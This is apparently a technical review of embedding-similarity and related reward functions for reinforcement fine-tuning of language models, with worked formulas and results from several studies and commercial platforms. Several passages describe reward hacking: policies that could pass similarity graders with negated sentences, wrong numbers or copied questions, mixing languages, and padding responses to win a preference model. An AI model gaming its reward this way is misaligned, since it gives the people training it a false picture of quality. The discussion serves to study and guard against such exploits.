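In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer and explain multiple-choice questions from the Italian medical-school entrance exam. Tutors had written a step-by-step explanation for each question. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model adapted to Italian. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on textbooks and then on the tutors' explanations. The encoder had 600 million parameters.

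Plain cosine similarity worked poorly as a reward because explanations of exam questions all resemble one another, so nearly every pair scores high. Pappone and colleagues therefore averaged the vectors of randomly chosen texts from the dataset and subtracted each response's similarity to that average:

similarity reward = 4 × (cosine with the reference − cosine with the average)

The factor of 4 spreads the results over roughly 0 to 1. The cosines in this table are invented, for a reference whose own cosine with the average is 0.70:

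| Response | Cosine with the reference | Cosine with the average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific explanation | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Generic explanation | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Exact copy of the reference | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Text that exaggerates what is unusual about the reference | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.60 |

If the subtracted number were the same for every response, it would cancel when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. It differs between responses, so it penalizes generic text. The last row shows that, as a side effect, a copy of the reference doesn't earn the highest possible reward. A policy may never find a text like the one in that row, and Pappone and colleagues found that rewards stayed between 0 and 1 in practice.

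The reward also gives up to 1 point each for a correct final answer, the required tags, and a non-empty reasoning block. So a correct answer with a poor explanation (a total of 3.1, say) scores higher than a wrong answer with a good one (2.9). Once the policy has learned the format, similarity matters most in groups where every answer is correct or every answer is wrong.

Pappone and colleagues trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using six rollouts per question. Three language models then compared pairs of explanations from different versions, and each version received an Elo rating, as in chess, based on these comparisons.

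| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| GRPO with embedding similarity | 1554 |
| GRPO with embedding similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 1507 |
| Textbook training only | 1504 |
| Textbook training and fine-tuning on explanations | 1485 |
| GRPO with an LLM judge | 1481 |
| Starting model | 1467 |

ROUGE-L is a word-overlap score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. By the standard Elo formula, the embedding reward's 47-point lead over ROUGE-L means winning about 57% of comparisons, and its 12-point lead over the combined reward means about 52%. The embedding reward seems to have produced somewhat better explanations than ROUGE-L did. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 58.1% with embedding similarity and 58.0% with either ROUGE-L or the LLM judge.

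The poor result with the LLM judge is surprising, since LLM judges also produced the ratings. Pappone and colleagues call that version less stable because its ratings varied more between runs. But according to their chart's caption, the same error bars reflect differences between the three judge models, which would indicate disagreement among judges rather than unstable training. Pappone and colleagues also acknowledge that a policy could still exploit the similarity reward in ways they didn't foresee.

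### Three ways to use a threshold

Pappone and colleagues reward every increase in similarity. Other developers have added a threshold, so a response that only shares the reference's topic earns little or nothing.

Zhang and colleagues used an embedding-similarity reward to train Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to describe photographs, geometry figures and chest X-rays. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (Gulluk and Gevaert, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about medical images, and compared the model's reasoning with a reference step by step.

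| Study | What the threshold does | Value | How the researchers chose it | Tested separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gives 0 up to the threshold and rescales the rest to between 0 and 1 | Not stated | The level the model reached after a short fine-tuning | No |
| Yan and colleagues | Gives +1 above the threshold and −1 otherwise | Rises from 0.7 to 0.8 | A search in steps of 0.1 | Partly, through that search |
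| Gulluk and Gevaert | Main reward has none; a variant penalizes pairs of steps below it | Not stated | Not stated | No |

**Zero below, rescaled above.** The formula used by Zhang and colleagues is:

reward = (cosine − threshold) / (1 − threshold) if the cosine is above the threshold, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold of 0.6, a cosine of 0.82 gives a reward of (0.82 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 0.55, and a cosine of 0.58 gives a reward of 0. The actual threshold may have been a little lower, because average similarity after the first fine-tuning was 0.56 for translation and 0.58 for headlines.

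Under GRPO, the rescaling has little effect compared with the cutoff, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the rescaling when similarity is the only part of the reward that varies. Four rollouts with cosines of 0.50, 0.54, 0.57 and 0.59 all get a reward of 0, so the policy doesn't learn from differences among poor responses. If one of them reaches 0.61, its reward is only 0.025, but its advantage is +1.73.

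Training with the similarity reward raised translation similarity from 0.56 to 0.72, and BLEU-4, a word-overlap score for translations, from 0.40 to 0.45. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did much better, reaching 0.83 and 0.60. GPT-5.2 also preferred the fine-tuned model's translations, 59.2% to 33.5%. For headlines, which can be worded well in many ways, it preferred the similarity-trained model's output, 51.2% to 35.1%. The similarity-trained translation model also kept more of its general ability, scoring 47.0 on a Chinese reading test, compared with 41.8 for the fine-tuned model.

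Yan and colleagues turn a similarity score into a yes-or-no reward and raise the threshold gradually, so that the policy can earn rewards while its answers are still rough. By their formula, the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.8 over the first sixteenth of the training examples. (One passage in the paper swaps these values, but the description of the search shows that 0.7 comes first.) During the same period, the policy receives the beginning of the reference answer and only has to finish it. The part it receives shrinks to nothing by the end of the period.

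The search for the two values presumably covered constant thresholds too, and raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 worked best. A separate test removed the answer beginnings and the threshold schedule together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The beginnings probably mattered more. On chest X-rays, a version with the same kind of reward but no curriculum had a BLEU-1 score of 0.118, barely above the untrained model's 0.116, while the full method reached 0.334. If a model knows too little about X-rays to pass the threshold, all its rollouts earn −1 and there is no gradient.

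**Comparing the steps in order.** Gulluk and Gevaert encode each reasoning step separately. They then use dynamic time warping, a method for aligning two sequences of different lengths, to match the policy's steps with the reference's. The steps must stay in order, but one step may match several. The method adds up the distances between matched steps along the cheapest alignment, and the reward is:

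reward = e^(−total distance / number of reference steps)

For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.82 corresponds to a distance of 0.6. If the policy writes as many steps as the reference and each matches at that distance, the reward is e^(−0.6), or 0.55. If it writes twice as many steps at the same distance, the total distance doubles and the reward falls to 0.30. This reward therefore discourages long reasoning unless the extra steps are almost identical to reference steps.

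Adding this term to the rewards for format and a correct answer raised average accuracy on six question sets from 65.9% to 68.9%, and accuracy rose on every set. The variant with a threshold reached 67.2%. It also required one-to-one matching and penalized gaps, so the threshold may not explain its lower score.

Language models wrote the reference reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, checked the steps. The policy may therefore have learned to imitate some steps that don't fit the image. The published scores cover only the final answers.

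### Wrong answers that stay close to the reference

Three kinds of false positive seem likely with any of these rewards. Negating a sentence changes only a word or two, so its vector may hardly change. Changing a number may also have little effect, since "12 mm" and "21 mm" appear in the same kinds of sentences. A response that copies the question may score well because it shares the answer's topic and most of its technical terms.

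Comparing step by step doesn't solve this. One of Gulluk and Gevaert's reference chains has ten steps, and the fourth is that the heart appears somewhat enlarged. Suppose a rollout copies the other nine and writes that the heart appears normal. If the two versions of the fourth step have a cosine of 0.875, their distance is 0.5. Dividing by ten reduces that to 0.05, so the rollout still gets a reward of 0.95 even though it contradicts its own conclusion.

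Yan and colleagues combine similarity with two other checks. An entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, compares the response with the reference in both directions. A second program extracts names and other entities from both texts and computes the F1 score of the overlap. With the published weights, the score is:

score = 0.6 × cosine + 0.28 × entailment + 0.12 × entity F1

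Yan and colleagues call the three checks complementary. They tried weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, including cosine similarity alone, and chose this mix because it had the highest combined score on four measures of similarity to the reference texts. Those measures don't count false positives, but the mix probably helps because each check covers a weakness of the others. The table shows how this could work for the reference "The scan shows a 12 mm nodule in the left lung." All the values are invented, and the table assumes that a contradiction gets an entailment score of 0.

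| Response | Cosine | Entailment | Entity F1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct paraphrase | 0.93 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| "The scan shows no 12 mm nodule in the left lung." | 0.97 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| The same sentence as the reference with "21 mm" | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| The same, if the entailment model overlooks the number | 0.97 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |
| "Does the scan show a nodule in the left lung?" | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

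A threshold of 0.8 on the cosine alone would accept all five. With the combined score, the negated sentence fails at 0.8 but just passes at the initial threshold of 0.7, with an unrounded score of 0.702. Most of the reduction in score comes from the entailment model. The entity check has so little weight that it can't reject a wrong number by itself.

It is unknown how often real encoders make these mistakes as graders. None of the four studies reports a false positive rate for negated sentences, changed numbers or copied questions. Zhang and colleagues tested their encoder on a small set of sentence pairs of varying similarity and found that its scores ranked them in the intended order, but they give no error rates. A developer could measure error rates without human labels by adapting Xin's audit of answer checkers, negating each reference text or changing a number in it and then counting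 how many altered versions still pass.

How much such errors would harm training depends on whether the policy can produce them systematically. Accepting a wrong number is like accepting the nearly correct answers that Egashira and colleagues' checker passed in arithmetic, where accuracy stopped improving but didn't collapse. Copying the question would be more harmful, because any policy can do it for any question without knowing the answer.

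Documented cases of a policy exploiting embedding similarity are rare, and none of these four studies contains a clear one. The closest is what Zhang and colleagues call reward hacking. Their encoder handles both Chinese and Tibetan, so a response that mixes the languages could still score well. They added a reward for staying in one language, and without it the policy often mixed the two. But similarity in the run without that reward ended at 0.23, compared with 0.72 under the full reward, and a policy that had exploited the encoder should have ended with high similarity. That run also rewarded BLEU, so it doesn't isolate the effect of similarity.

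This lack of cases is only weak evidence that the reward is safe. Most of these runs also rewarded something else, such as a correct answer, and the researchers mostly weren't looking for exploits.

### A small model that learns what closeness should mean

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Zongxia Li et al., 2025) keeps the reference text but replaces the fixed similarity formula with a trained grader called PrefBERT. This 150-million-parameter model reads the reference and the response together and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

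PrefBERT reads both texts at once, so it can compare individual words, whereas cosine similarity compares vectors that an ordinary encoder has produced from each text separately. PrefBERT was also trained to predict quality ratings for about 19,000 answers. The ratings ran from 1 to 5 and were rescaled to between 0 and 1, so a rating of 4 becomes (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75. From these ratings, it can learn that one wrong word sometimes matters more than ten harmless differences in wording.

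Li and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on general instructions, requests for longer texts and questions from Reddit. They compared PrefBERT with ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which matches each token's vector with the most similar one in the other text. They also tested GRM-LLaMA-3B, a preference model that scores responses without a reference. GPT-4 rated the trained models' responses from 1 to 5, and four of the researchers rated responses to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them.

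| Training | 1.5B model, GPT-4 | 3B model, GPT-4 | 3B model, people | Average words, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRM-LLaMA-3B | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

With GPT-4 as the judge, PrefBERT clearly beat both similarity scores. Human ratings also favored PrefBERT, but less decisively. Its overall average of 3.36 is lower than its averages on the three datasets (3.55, 3.60 and 3.50), which is impossible, so at least one of these figures is wrong. In the human rankings, its estimated overall win rate among seven models was 17.4%, barely above ROUGE-L's 17.1%. Training with PrefBERT also raised the share of the 3-billion-parameter model's responses that used headings and other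 markup from 29% to 81%. The raters found such responses easier to read, so some of the gain may come from layout.

Using BERTScore as the reward lowered the smaller model's GPT-4 rating from 3.21 to 2.47. Poor reference answers may explain this drop more simply than reward hacking does. Fine-tuning on the references lowered the rating about as much, to 2.57 (last row of the table), and Li and colleagues describe many of these Reddit answers as casual, low in quality or factually wrong. A policy rewarded for resembling poor references will write poor answers even if the grader measures resemblance perfectly. Pappone and colleagues had explanations from professional tutors, which may be one reason their similarity reward worked better.

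Li and colleagues suggest that ROUGE-L and BERTScore failed because they gave too weak a signal. During training of the larger model, the average reward rose by only 0.05 with ROUGE-L and 0.25 with BERTScore. But GRPO amplifies small differences in score, so a narrow range is a problem only when those differences mostly reflect word choice.

The clearest reward hacking in this study occurred when the preference model supplied the reward. The policy learned that longer responses scored higher, and its responses reached the length limit by step 60. GPT-4 rated these responses highest among those of the trained models, but people preferred the untrained model's responses. Grading by similarity to a reference of moderate length gives some protection against this, since padding usually makes a response less similar to the reference.

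Li and colleagues didn't test cosine similarity between whole texts, with or without a subtracted average, so we don't know whether PrefBERT would beat the reward in *Shaping Explanations*.

### The policy's own probability of the reference

RLPR and VeriFree, two methods from 2025, use a reference answer without an encoder or a judge. After the policy writes its reasoning, a program replaces the policy's answer with the reference and computes the probability the policy assigns to it. Reasoning that makes the reference more probable gets a higher reward. VeriFree uses the probability of the whole reference, while RLPR averages the probabilities of its tokens and subtracts the average that the policy assigns them without reasoning. For a reference of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the whole has a probability of 0.36 and the average is 0.65. The difference matters for long answers,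 because 100 tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.00003. Both methods avoid the encoder's errors with negation to some extent, since a policy whose reasoning leads to "enlarged" should assign a low probability to "not enlarged". But they also depend on the reference's exact wording, so sound reasoning gets a lower reward if the policy would have phrased the answer differently.

### Text-similarity graders in commercial fine-tuning

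Some companies offer ready-made similarity rewards to customers who fine-tune models. OpenAI documents a text-similarity grader that supports approximate string matching, several word-overlap scores (including BLEU and ROUGE) and cosine similarity between embeddings. Cosine similarity is available only for evaluating models, so a customer who uses this grader for reinforcement fine-tuning can reward the model only for similar wording.

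OpenAI is also phasing out this option. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide says the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. Existing active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a company email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on its developer forum. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for the evaluation platform, where cosine similarity is available.

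Microsoft still offers a similar service on its Azure cloud. Its *reinforcement fine tuning* documentation describes a text-similarity grader with approximate matching, word-overlap scores and a configurable pass threshold. In April 2026, Microsoft extended this training for OpenAI's o4-mini to more than 13 regions and added three GPT-4.1 models as graders. Seekr's *Reinforcement tuning* documentation also includes a text-similarity grader among the reward functions for its platform.
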